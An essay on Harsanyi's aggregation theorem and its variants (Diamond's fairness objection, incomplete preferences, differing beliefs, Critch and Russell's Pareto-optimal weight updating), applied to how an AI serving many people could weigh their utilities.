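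The reply shows that a sum of utilities doesn't impose one way of life on everyone. But it doesn't mention Harsanyi, and it is most convincing where people conflict least. Chinese people disagree with each other too, so even the first case needs weights. In the last case, Russell is right that somebody must make a tradeoff, but that doesn't establish which tradeoff to make or that it should be a sum.

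### One good choice and a whole ranking

Abram Demski wrote "Comparing Utilities" (2020) partly to clear up misunderstandings among alignment researchers. The essay starts from the fact that different people's utility numbers have no common scale. Demski argues that, even so, if a group's decisions must respect every Pareto improvement, Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted sum of those utilities, which leaves the weights to be chosen.

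In the discussion under the essay, a reader objected that Pareto improvements involve no comparison between people, so we can't learn anything from them about real tradeoffs. Demski replied that we can learn surprisingly much by combining them with the VNM axioms, because anyone who accepts both as ideals must accept a version of preference utilitarianism as an ideal. Both have a point, since the theorem doesn't determine how much of Ben's utility the AI should give up for a unit of Ann's, but it does require the rate to be the same in every decision.

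Writers who shorten the argument can easily leave out this consistency. In his slides for a 2019 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell credits Harsanyi with the result that a "Pareto-optimal policy optimizes a linear combination" when people share a prior. The statement is true, but it has a simpler justification than Harsanyi's theorem and, on its own, implies less than the theorem does.

We can see the simpler reason on a graph with Ann's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. In the holiday example, Amsterdam is at (0, 1), Bangkok at (0.75, 0.5) and Cardiff at (1, 0). A lottery between two cities lies on the straight line between them, so if the AI can use lotteries, its options fill the triangle with the three cities at its corners. The triangle is convex, which means it has no dents or holes.

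An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better for one person without being worse for another. Bangkok is Pareto optimal because every other point in the triangle is either further left or further down. Because the triangle is convex, we can lay a ruler against it so that the ruler touches Bangkok and the whole triangle is on one side. All points along the ruler's edge have the same weighted sum of utilities, with weights that depend on the ruler's slope. Points beyond the ruler have a higher weighted sum, but the AI can't reach any of them. So for those weights, Bangkok has the highest weighted sum available.

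The edge of the ruler is a supporting line. *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, Diffractor's online essay on bargaining theory, recommends learning this proof because it lets us work backwards from an outcome to the weight each person was given. We may only get a range of weights. At Bangkok, we can tilt the ruler without cutting into the triangle, so Ann's weight could be anything from two thirds of Ben's to twice Ben's.

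The supporting-line result requires the AI only to pick one Pareto-optimal option. The AI doesn't have to satisfy the VNM axioms or even have a ranking. Because the result covers only a single choice, it doesn't show that the AI will use the same weights next time.

Suppose an AI always chooses the option with the highest *product* of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. Bangkok is no longer available, so the AI chooses between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Either city alone gives a product of 0, so the AI tosses a coin, which gives Ann and Ben 0.5 each and a product of 0.25. Only equal weights fit this choice. Now replace Cardiff with Dakar, which Ann would love (a utility of 4) and Ben would dislike as much as Cardiff (0). The AI tosses a coin again, for a product of 2 × 0.5 = 1. This choice fits only if Ann's weight is a quarter of Ben's.

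| Available cities | The AI's choice | Ann | Ben | Ann's weight ÷ Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Cardiff | Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Amsterdam, Dakar | Coin toss | 2 | 0.5 | 1/4 |

Each choice is Pareto optimal and maximizes some weighted sum, but no single weighted sum fits both. Harsanyi's theorem rules out this AI only because the theorem assumes the VNM axioms, which the AI violates by preferring a coin toss between two cities to either city. A designer who only wants each individual choice to be Pareto optimal has no reason yet to give the AI fixed weights.

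Facing many choices does provide a reason. Suppose Ann and Ben don't know which of two pairs of cities will be available, and each pair is equally likely. If the AI tosses a coin in both cases, Ann's expected utility is 1.25 and Ben's is 0.5. Planning to choose Amsterdam over Cardiff but Dakar over Amsterdam raises Ann's expected utility to 2 and leaves Ben's at 0.5. Under this plan, Ann loses in one case but gains more in the other, a trade the AI misses by choosing case by case.

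The same argument applies to complete plans as well as single choices. A Pareto-optimal plan maximizes one weighted sum of people's utilities, so every choice in the plan that has some chance of arising must maximize that same sum. Hänni makes the related point in a footnote that, given a probability distribution over the choices a group will face, we can state a more demanding Pareto condition than the usual one.

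This may be a better argument for a sovereign than Harsanyi's own, because a sovereign would make a huge number of decisions in pursuit of one goal, and the argument doesn't assume that the sovereign satisfies the VNM axioms. It still requires people to agree on how likely each case is. It also relies on people's judgments of the plan before anyone knows which case will arise, so Ben might accept a plan that includes Dakar and still feel cheated when he arrives there.

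### Where the reasoning appears now

Some researchers now cite Harsanyi in work on ordinary chatbots. Developers often train a language model by asking people which of two responses they prefer, fitting a "reward model" to the answers, and training the language model to produce responses that score highly. But people disagree about which responses are better, so developers must decide what a single score should represent. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the population's average utility for each response. It justifies this target with Harsanyi's theorem, and its assumptions include equal treatment of users.

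Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix footnote that their utilities are for sure outcomes, while Harsanyi's are for lotteries. This difference is important because their model infers how much a user prefers one response to another from how reliably the user picks it, and a number obtained this way needn't match the user's attitude to risk. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up VNM utilities, but not other numbers that merely rank the outcomes correctly. The square roots of Ann's and Ben's utilities also rank the outcomes correctly, but adding them led the planner to overrule both people. So the theorem gives only loose support to the average that Aouad and colleagues want to estimate, although there may be other good reasons to estimate it.

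In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), Tyler John comes much closer to proposing a sovereign. John suggests aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function." Under deep democracy, the outcome would depend on how many people cared about something and how much, so even very unusual values would have some influence on the future, whereas majority rule allows 51% of people to ignore everyone else. John describes the ideal as more or less equivalent to "enlightened preference utilitarianism."

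The case for the proposal doesn't rely on Harsanyi's theorem, although the proposal sounds like his conclusion. John argues that most people won't get to choose an AGI's values, that imposing your own values on everyone would be coercive, and that if everybody tried to do so, the resulting race would destroy a great deal of value. Sharing influence is also a hedge in case the moral theory that would otherwise have won is wrong. Someone could accept all these reasons to compromise while rejecting the VNM axioms.

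In the comments on the post, John favored Nash bargaining, which chooses the option with the highest product of people's gains over some default. This is the rule that gave Ann and Ben two coin tosses, if we take each person's zero as the default. John likes it partly because it doesn't require comparing people's utilities. If we double all of Ann's numbers, every product doubles and the choice stays the same.

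John added that people should ideally strike one bargain over everything they value, rather than a separate one on each issue. The supporting-line result then applies to the whole plan, so an AGI that carried out the bargain would in effect maximize a weighted sum. But the weights would come from the bargain and depend on the default, whereas Mennen wanted to put everyone's utilities on a common scale before adding them.

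## Must people and the AI be expected-utility maximizers?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each member of the group and the planner satisfy the VNM axioms. This assumption is harder to defend for the planner, because the independence axiom conflicts with a common idea of fairness.

### Diamond's coin

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin, because neither outcome is better than the other but whoever goes without should have had a fair chance. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) uses a case like this to introduce an objection that the economist Peter Diamond made to Harsanyi in 1967.

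A planner who satisfies the VNM axioms can't agree that the coin toss is better. If the planner is indifferent between giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Ben, it must also be indifferent between the toss and either outcome, since no lottery can be better than its best prize.

The earlier planner that adds the square roots of people's *expected* utilities does prefer the toss, by 1.41 to 1, and so violates independence. But it satisfies even the strong Pareto condition, because its score rises whenever one person's expected utility rises and nobody else's falls.

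Economists call this an ex ante rule because it judges people's prospects before the uncertainty resolves, whereas an ex post rule judges their outcomes afterward. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that we can apply the Pareto principle at either stage. Harsanyi's planner respects people's preferences over prospects and maximizes expected utility over outcomes, but a planner who cares about equality must give up one of the two. The planner who takes square roots first and averages afterward keeps independence but loses the ex ante Pareto principle. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) note in *Fair Utilitarianism* that this is true of such rules in general.

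*Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey 2006) defends the ex post side against Diamond. One criterion it studies is the expected value of the "equal-equivalent", the level of utility that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. If we compare outcomes by adding square roots, the equal-equivalent of A is 0.25, since two people with 0.25 each also score 1. The coin toss is then worth 0.25 too. C is worth 0.4, because it gives each person 0.4, so a planner using this criterion also overrules Ann and Ben.

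In the kidney case, the disagreement makes little practical difference, because a planner who adds utilities with equal weights is indifferent between A, B and the toss, and can use the coin to break the tie. The disagreement matters when holding the lottery does some harm. Suppose the delay damages the kidney, so that it is worth only 0.6 to whoever wins, and each patient's expected utility is 0.3. The total is 0.6, compared with 1 for giving someone the undamaged kidney immediately, so the utilitarian planner skips the lottery. The square-root planner scores the lottery at 1.10 and the immediate transplant at 1, so it holds the lottery. It would do so as long as the delay destroyed less than half the kidney's value, which seems a large loss to accept for a coin toss.

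### Replies to Diamond

In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) argued that the axioms of expected utility are inescapable for policy decisions. He thought that anyone who believes summing utilities allows too much inequality should give up the individualism behind the Pareto condition rather than the axioms.

For a single person, the usual argument for independence is that only one of a lottery's prizes will occur, so the others can't affect how good that one is. This argument is less convincing for a group. If Ben loses, whether he has a complaint seems to depend on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

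We can sometimes justify a lottery without rejecting independence. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge thought the crew should have drawn lots, partly to guard against partiality and oppression. A utilitarian can accept that reason, since it concerns the consequences of letting the crew choose. But it doesn't justify a lottery when everyone knows the planner is impartial, and Diamond's objection still applies in that case.

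Another reply, which the philosopher John Broome has discussed, is that Diamond described the outcomes incompletely. Losing a fair lottery is different from being passed over, just as earning money is different from stealing it. Suppose being passed over lowers the loser's utility by 0.2. Giving Ann the kidney outright then yields a total of 0.8, while the toss still yields 1, so a planner who adds utilities prefers the toss.

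Bradley and Stefánsson agree that we must describe outcomes carefully, but warn that redescribing them may lead to contradictions. For example, the VNM axioms cover every lottery over the outcomes. If "Ann wins a fair toss" is an outcome, this includes a lottery that gives it for certain, and no such lottery can exist. The reply also works only if unfair treatment is bad for Ben. If Ben doesn't care how he lost, but the planner still objects to the procedure, the planner will violate Pareto indifference by ranking one procedure above another when both people are indifferent between them.

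### Why not toss again?

A planner who likes coin tosses may never stop tossing. Suppose the coin lands heads and Ann wins the kidney. The square-root planner can give it to her, which scores 1, or toss again, which scores 1.41. It tosses again, and it faces the same choice after every toss.

Epstein and Segal answer that the planner should count the chances people have already had. A plan to toss once gives each patient a chance of 1/2 and scores 1.41. A plan to toss again after heads gives Ann a chance of 1/4 and Ben 3/4, and scores 1.37. If the planner keeps this ranking after the coin lands heads, it will give Ann the kidney without tossing again.

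They also show what happens when a planner chooses afresh after a chance event. Two people compete for one unit of health, worth 10 to either of them, and share two units of money. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second is worth 1. The planner maximizes the product of expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so the winner gets 12, the loser gets 2, and each expects 7. But after the toss, sticking to the plan gives a product of 12 × 2 = 24, while giving the loser all the money gives 10 × 3 = 30, so the planner switches. Before the toss, this lowers each person's expected utility to 6.5, so both would prefer a planner that sticks to the plan.

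To carry out the plan, the planner must change its formula after the toss from u₁u₂ to

u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂,

where person 1 is the winner. Sticking to the plan now scores 172, and giving the loser all the money scores 156. The extra weight on the winner offsets the pull toward compensating the loser, who has already had a fair chance.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the right choice depend on things that might have happened and didn't. Two AIs with the same options and the same people to consider could have to act differently because one had tossed a coin earlier.

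It also raises the question of when to start counting people's chances. Harsanyi asked in 1975 why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than the natural lottery that has already determined people's genes and circumstances. Epstein and Segal accept that the natural lottery can count. Suppose surgeons could exchange organs without risk or cost, and someone's kidney failed. The government could force a randomly chosen person to swap kidneys with the patient. A utilitarian would be indifferent, since one person ends up with the bad kidney either way. On Epstein and Segal's view, if everyone started with the same chance of kidney failure, the natural lottery was already fair, and a second one would make things worse.

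But their theory doesn't specify the starting date. An AI sovereign that counted from the day it was switched on would ignore a lifetime of earlier bad luck. If it counted from before everyone's birth, it would need to know what chances people had then.

### A formula for fair chances

Epstein and Segal also propose a replacement for Harsanyi's sum. They keep the VNM axioms for individuals, continuity for society and strong Pareto, but replace society's independence axiom with two other conditions:

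- Randomization preference: if society is indifferent between x and y, but one person prefers x and another prefers y, society prefers a fair coin toss between them to either one.
- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between x and y, it is also indifferent between a lottery with a 2/3 chance of x and a 1/3 chance of y and the same lottery with the chances reversed. The same goes for any other pair of chances.

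Mixture symmetry rests on the idea that if the claims of those who prefer x balance the claims of those who prefer y, a lottery that favors x should be no better than one that favors y to the same degree. Even this mild-sounding condition excludes the square-root planner. That planner is indifferent between A and an outcome in which both people get 0.25, yet it gives a lottery with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of the equal outcome a score of 1.15, and a lottery with those chances reversed a score of 1.09.

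Epstein and Segal prove that society's ranking must instead follow a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, built only from the utilities, their squares and the products of pairs. If Ann and Ben have expected utilities a and b, one family of such rules is

W = λ(a² + b²) + 2ab,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 1 the formula becomes (a + b)², which ranks lotteries exactly as the sum does. Lower values of λ put more weight on equality.

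| | Ann | Ben | Square-root rule | Quadratic rule, λ = 1/2 | Quadratic formula, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | **1.41** | **0.75** | 1 |

With λ = 1/2, the planner would give up about 18% of the kidney's value to hold a lottery, compared with 50% for the square-root planner. So it is possible to value fair chances without giving up a great deal for them.

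A weakness of the argument for mixture symmetry is that it seems to apply to three options as well. If society is indifferent between x, y and z, then swapping the chances of x and y while leaving z's alone seemingly shouldn't matter. But when z is the same as y, this version implies that every lottery between x and y is equally good, so tossing a coin is no better than simply choosing one. Epstein and Segal reject the three-option version because they think z breaks the symmetry between x and y. Anyone who finds both versions equally convincing has to give up the view that tossing a coin has value.

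The λ rule also needs more information about people than a sum does. Adding 1 to all of Ann's utilities never changes a utilitarian ranking, but with λ = 1/2 it raises A's score to 2 and B's to 3, so the planner is no longer indifferent between them. A planner using this rule must therefore find a common zero for everyone's utility as well as a common unit.

### People who break the axioms

People violate the VNM axioms too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites evidence that people's choices depend on how the options are worded, and that they misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Some violations are sensible. Epstein and Segal mention a military draft lottery, in which people have to make plans before they know the result. Someone might prefer a draw today to one in three years with the same odds, but a VNM utility function over the final results can't represent that preference.

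Bradley and Stefánsson ask whether dropping expected utility for individuals could reconcile Diamond's preference for a coin toss with a planner who adds up individual utilities. Suppose getting the kidney for certain is worth 1 to each of the two patients, and a half chance of it is worth 0.6 rather than 0.5. The coin toss is then worth 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to either patient outright, so the planner tosses the coin even without any special concern for fairness.

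Whether the planner prefers to toss a coin for the kidney depends on the patients' attitude to risk. Let the kidney's benefit be 1, and let c be the sure benefit that is as good for a patient as half a chance of the kidney. Let e be the benefit for which the planner is indifferent between giving e to both patients and giving the kidney to one. The planner prefers the toss only if c is greater than e. If the planner adds up benefits, e is 0.5, but a risk-averse patient's c is below 0.5. So this planner would avoid the toss because Ann and Ben dislike risk.

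A planner that is averse to inequality has a lower e and may still toss the coin, but only if its aversion to inequality is stronger than the patients' aversion to risk. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rank-dependent theories, the most common alternatives to expected utility as accounts of rational choice, can support Diamond's judgment only with ad hoc assumptions about how these attitudes match. They favor a theory in which people can value a chance for its own sake.

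### People who can't decide

Sometimes a person neither prefers one option nor finds the two equally good. Suppose Ann is sure that Cardiff is best and Amsterdam worst, but can't decide how good Bangkok is. We can represent her preferences with a set of utility functions that all assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, but assign Bangkok different values from 0.4 to 0.75. Ann prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. She then prefers Bangkok to a 0.3 chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise), but can't compare Bangkok with a 0.6 chance.

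Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, prove a version of the theorem that drops completeness for both individuals and society but keeps the other axioms. If society finds x at least as good as y whenever everyone does, and a technical condition holds, then society, like each individual, has a set of utility functions. Each of society's functions is a weighted sum of functions taken from the individuals' sets, with no negative weights. An individual's weight may depend on which of their functions the planner is using.

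If society satisfies only Pareto indifference, the sum can include each person twice, with a positive weight on one utility function from that person's set and a negative weight on another.

This is useful even if people have complete preferences. Danan and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to identify those preferences only partially, and an AI that learned what people want from their behavior would be in this position.

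Society's ranking can also be less complete than its members' rankings. In the original holiday example, Ann and Ben have precise utilities, with Bangkok at 0.75 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. Suppose the planner isn't sure how to weigh them and accepts any weight for Ann from 0.8 to 1.25 times Ben's. The planner can't rank Amsterdam against Cardiff, but Bangkok has the highest total at every weight in that range. So a planner can sometimes make a good decision without settling on exact weights. But if it accepts every possible ratio, it can rank two options only when nobody disagrees about them.

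A planner can also be more decisive than its members, which is more worrying in an AI sovereign. Suppose Ben now shares all of Ann's tastes and doubts. The planner could pick the utility function that puts Bangkok at 0.75, discard the rest, and rank Bangkok above a 0.6 chance of Cardiff. Neither Ann nor Ben ranks these two options, so the planner violates no unanimous preference.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a condition to prevent this. If nobody considers x at least as good as y, the planner must not do so either. They prove that, as long as everyone agrees about at least one pair of outcomes, the planner must take account of every combination of people's utility functions. Together with the usual Pareto condition, this means that if everybody has the same set of utility functions, the planner must have it too. A sovereign that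 followed both conditions couldn't settle a question about which everyone was undecided in the same way. But keeping everyone's doubts would leave it unable to compare many more options.

### Aggregation without expected utility

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, go much further and require neither completeness, continuity nor independence, for individuals or for society. They start from one ranking of the prospects a person might face, which applies to everybody and already includes comparisons between people. Three axioms then determine society's ranking. A commenter on a forum post about the work, also titled *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, sets them out compactly:

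- Anteriority: society's ranking depends only on the prospect that each person faces.
- Reduction to Prospects: if everyone faces the same prospect and is certain to end up equally well off, society ranks lotteries as the individual ranking does.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: if a coin decides between two lotteries, swapping people's places in one of them makes no difference.

Society must therefore rank lotteries the way a person would if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. In the earlier example, one policy gives three people utilities of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives each of them 5. If the individual ranking follows expected utility, the first policy is better, by an average of 7 to 5. If it depends only on the worst possible outcome, the second is better, by 5 to 1. So without the expected utility axioms we can still combine people's interests, but the result may not be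 a sum. McCarthy and colleagues show that adding a strong independence axiom for the individual ranking restores expected total utility, although the "utility" may be a list of numbers rather than a single one.

None of this answers Diamond's objection. Giving Ann the kidney outright is the same as tossing a coin and giving it to her whichever way it lands. If we swap Ann and Ben on tails, we get the fair toss. Two-Stage Anonymity implies that the fair toss and giving Ann the kidney outright are equally good, so someone who agrees with Diamond should reject that axiom even though it doesn't mention expected utility.

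### Does an AI need complete preferences?

One argument for completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose an AI prefers Bangkok with a $10 voucher to Bangkok alone, but can't compare either with Cardiff. It might swap Bangkok and the voucher for Cardiff, then swap Cardiff for Bangkok alone, and so lose the voucher. But the AI can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, which only requires it to remember its past, as Epstein and Segal's planner does.

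*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that expected utility theory is unnecessary for rational agency, and that engineers could build tool-like AIs whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any single utility function. This seems right for tools but less helpful for a sovereign, which would have to weigh hospitals against roads and this generation against the next. The paper instead proposes many AI systems with different roles, rather than one that serves the preferences of all humanity.

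A sovereign could still act without a complete ranking, as long as it had an option that no other option beats, as Bangkok was when the weights were uncertain. If there were several such options, it could ask people to choose among them.

Whether an AI will defer to people depends partly on what it assumes about them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that learns a human's utility from the human's choices and can either act or defer to the human, who can switch it off. If the human is fully rational, the robot always has reason to defer. But a human who must choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes complete preferences will interpret this as a mistake, which gives it less reason to defer. Developers create this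 problem when they ask people which of two chatbot responses is better and don't let them answer that they can't compare the two.

Benavoli and colleagues also want an AI to violate continuity. If an AI satisfies continuity, a valuable enough task can outweigh an instruction to shut down. They propose giving obedience to the instruction absolute priority over the task, just as the first letter of a word has priority over the second in a dictionary. But then even a tiny increase in the chance of obeying would outweigh any benefit to people.

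For a sovereign, this priority also conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. Suppose everyone would accept a one-in-a-billion risk that the AI ignores a shutdown command in exchange for a cure for cancer. An AI with the absolute priority would refuse the trade, which violates the Pareto condition. If people shared the priority, there would be no conflict, but their preferences would violate continuity, so they would have no VNM utilities to add.

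## What if people disagree about the facts or about time?

Every lottery in Harsanyi's theorem has known probabilities. Ann and Ben may disagree about how good Cardiff is, but not about how likely a lottery is to take them there. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, find this rather restrictive, because much disagreement is about what will work, as when people who all want peace and prosperity argue over how to get them.

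The assumption is harmless for coins and roulette wheels. But Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, doubt that objective probabilities exist for something like a financial crisis in 2060. For such cases economists often use a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, in which each person prefers the option with the highest expected utility, calculated from their own probabilities and utilities. If people's probabilities differ, a planner may have to choose between adding up utilities and respecting a unanimous preference.

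### A bet on a cake

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show this with an example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

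Alice and Bob could tell the robot to split the cake, which gives them 20 each. Or they could tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this second plan by her own probabilities, and Bob also expects 27 by his. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the color.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this bet. If the two weights add up to 1, its choice depends on Alice's weight as follows.

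| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| *(The bet)* | *Gives it to whoever was right* | *27* | *27* |

If Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could use the color to break the tie. But Alice would still expect at most 20. With equal weights, the robot splits the cake, though both people would have preferred the bet.

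### How the weights have to move

The supporting-line result still applies to complete plans when beliefs differ, as long as we calculate each person's expected utility with that person's own probabilities. So a Pareto-optimal plan maximizes a weighted sum of what Alice expects and what Bob expects. Alice's expectation is 0.9 times her utility if the cake is red plus 0.1 times her utility if it is green. For Bob, the two numbers are the other way round. If the starting weights are w₁ for Alice and w₂ for Bob, the robot's treatment of a red cake therefore affects the sum only through

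0.9 × w₁ × Alice's utility + 0.1 × w₂ × Bob's utility.

When the robot sees a red cake, it should act as if someone had multiplied Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Critch and Russell prove that this holds in general. Suppose an AI has made a series of observations o. A plan is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the AI always picks the action a that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[u₁ | o, a] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[u₂ | o, a].

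P₁(o) is the probability that the first principal assigned in advance to the AI's observations o, given the AI's past actions. E₁[u₁ | o, a] is the utility that this principal would expect from action a after learning o. The AI thus uses each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal, and it shifts weight toward whoever predicted its observations better.

If the weights start at 0.5 each, they become 0.45 and 0.05 when the cake is red. Only their ratio matters, so we can rescale them to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, Bob gets it. If Alice and Bob had given the color the same probability, both weights would have been multiplied by the same number. Their ratio would not have changed, and the weighted sum would have stayed fixed.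 Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, later built a simple agent that works this way.

The update has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines a coin flip that decides whether Alice's beliefs about the world are true and her wishes are the right ones to satisfy, or Bob's are. The weights are then the AI's beliefs about how the coin landed, and a red cake is evidence both that Alice's beliefs are true and that her wishes are the right ones. Critch acknowledges that people often consider it an error to mix "is" and "ought" like this, but he suggests that somebody whose values shifted this way might feel that they were finding the answer to a moral question.

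### Power for good forecasters

One cake was enough to move the ratio of the weights from 1:1 to 9:1, and a sovereign would observe far more than that. Even small differences in accuracy would add up. Suppose Ann is certain that each day has a 60% chance of rain, Ben is certain that it is 50%, and they start with equal weights. If it rains on 60 of the first 100 days, Ann's weight is about 7.5 times Ben's. If it rains on 600 of the first 1,000, her weight is more than 500 million times his. From then on, Ben's wishes hardly affect anything the AI does, even in matters unrelated to the weather.

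Ben would have done better if he had been less certain, because he could have learned from the rain. His forecasts would then have moved closer to Ann's, and the ratio of their weights would have leveled off. So the rule most reduces the weight of people who are both wrong and stubborn. This is a strange principle for a government, though it may sound fair for a bet, because being bad at forecasting doesn't make someone's pain or poverty matter less.

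Critch argues that the principals have to accept the shift in weights, since otherwise they would be turning down a deal they both want. He has in mind countries deciding whether to share a powerful AI or race to build their own. Sharing is more attractive if the plan lets each country expect to gain from betting on its own beliefs. Critch and Russell add that this works only if the principals still uphold the agreement after it has settled their bets. A country that had lost nearly all its weight would have an obvious reason to turn the AI off.

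The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own. Critch considers this unrealistic if Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't, because she should then try to learn from him. People might also misreport their beliefs to gain influence. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so an AI that ignored Bob from the beginning could satisfy it.

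### When people agree for opposite reasons

A different response is that a planner has no duty to respect a unanimous preference of this kind. Gilboa and colleagues imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn but can still back out. For each, winning has a utility of 1, no duel 0, and losing, which is fatal, −5. Each therefore wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each believes his chance is at least 85%, which gives fighting an expected utility of at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1. So both prefer the duel, and the Pareto condition requires society to prefer it too.

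But the two chances of winning can't add up to 170%. The gentlemen agree about the duel only because they disagree about both who should win and who will. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this "spurious unanimity". His own example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbor. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. The others treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to make it a little more convenient. Mongin argues that a planner needs reasons, that these can come only from the people's own reasons, and that the people's reasons conflict. So the planner isn't bound to prefer the bridge or to reject it.

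Mongin shows that such cases are very common. Even the small disagreement about rain is enough to create one. Ann gives a probability of 54%, and Ben 45%, to the event that it rains and a fair spinner also misses one tenth of its dial. If the planner promises Ann's favorite city when this event happens and Ben's when it doesn't, both prefer this to the reverse arrangement, because each thinks their own favorite is the more likely outcome.

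A planner who gives people equal weights can object to both the duel and the bet on the cake without knowing who is right. The duel yields a total of −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 for no duel. The bet yields 30 whatever the color, compared with 40 for splitting the cake, because the second half is worth only 10 to someone who already has the first. The case against betting is weaker if half a cake is worth 15. Then the total is 30 whether they bet or split it, and Alice and Bob each still expect 27 from the bet.

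Markets raise the same problem, since people often trade because they disagree about what an asset will be worth. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish such trade from trade based on different tastes. Tastes can't be wrong, but if two people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. They propose that unanimous preference should count only if some single belief could justify it for everyone. The bet on the cake fails this test because that belief would have to give red a probability above 2/3 to justify the bet for Alice and below 1/3 to justify it for Bob. The duel also fails, but the bridge might pass if those who want to modernize would also like a little more convenience.

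### No single set of beliefs will do

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer has one set of probabilities and one utility function. Several theorems show that such a planner can't always respect people's unanimous preferences when their beliefs differ.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values. They also assume that the group holds any belief its members all share, and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. They prove that the group must then take its beliefs from a single member.

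In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) reached a similar conclusion within Savage's framework. If the planner satisfies Savage's axioms and weak Pareto, it must copy either its probabilities or its utilities from one person. No planner can satisfy both Savage's axioms and strong Pareto. Both results assume that people's beliefs and tastes are varied enough, and there are exceptions when they aren't.

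According to Mongin, the proof applies the Pareto principle to cases where people agree for the same reasons and then to cases where they agree for opposite reasons. The first kind of case leads to something like Harsanyi's sum, and the second conflicts with it. The cake example showed part of this conflict. A robot with moderate weights splits the cake, which neither person wants, and a robot with lopsided weights avoids this only by always giving the cake to the same person.

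This doesn't apply to Critch and Russell's AI, because it isn't a planner of this kind. It judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. It also gives more weight to Alice getting the cake when the cake is red, although neither Alice nor Bob cares about the color.

Gilboa and colleagues instead weaken the Pareto condition so that it applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

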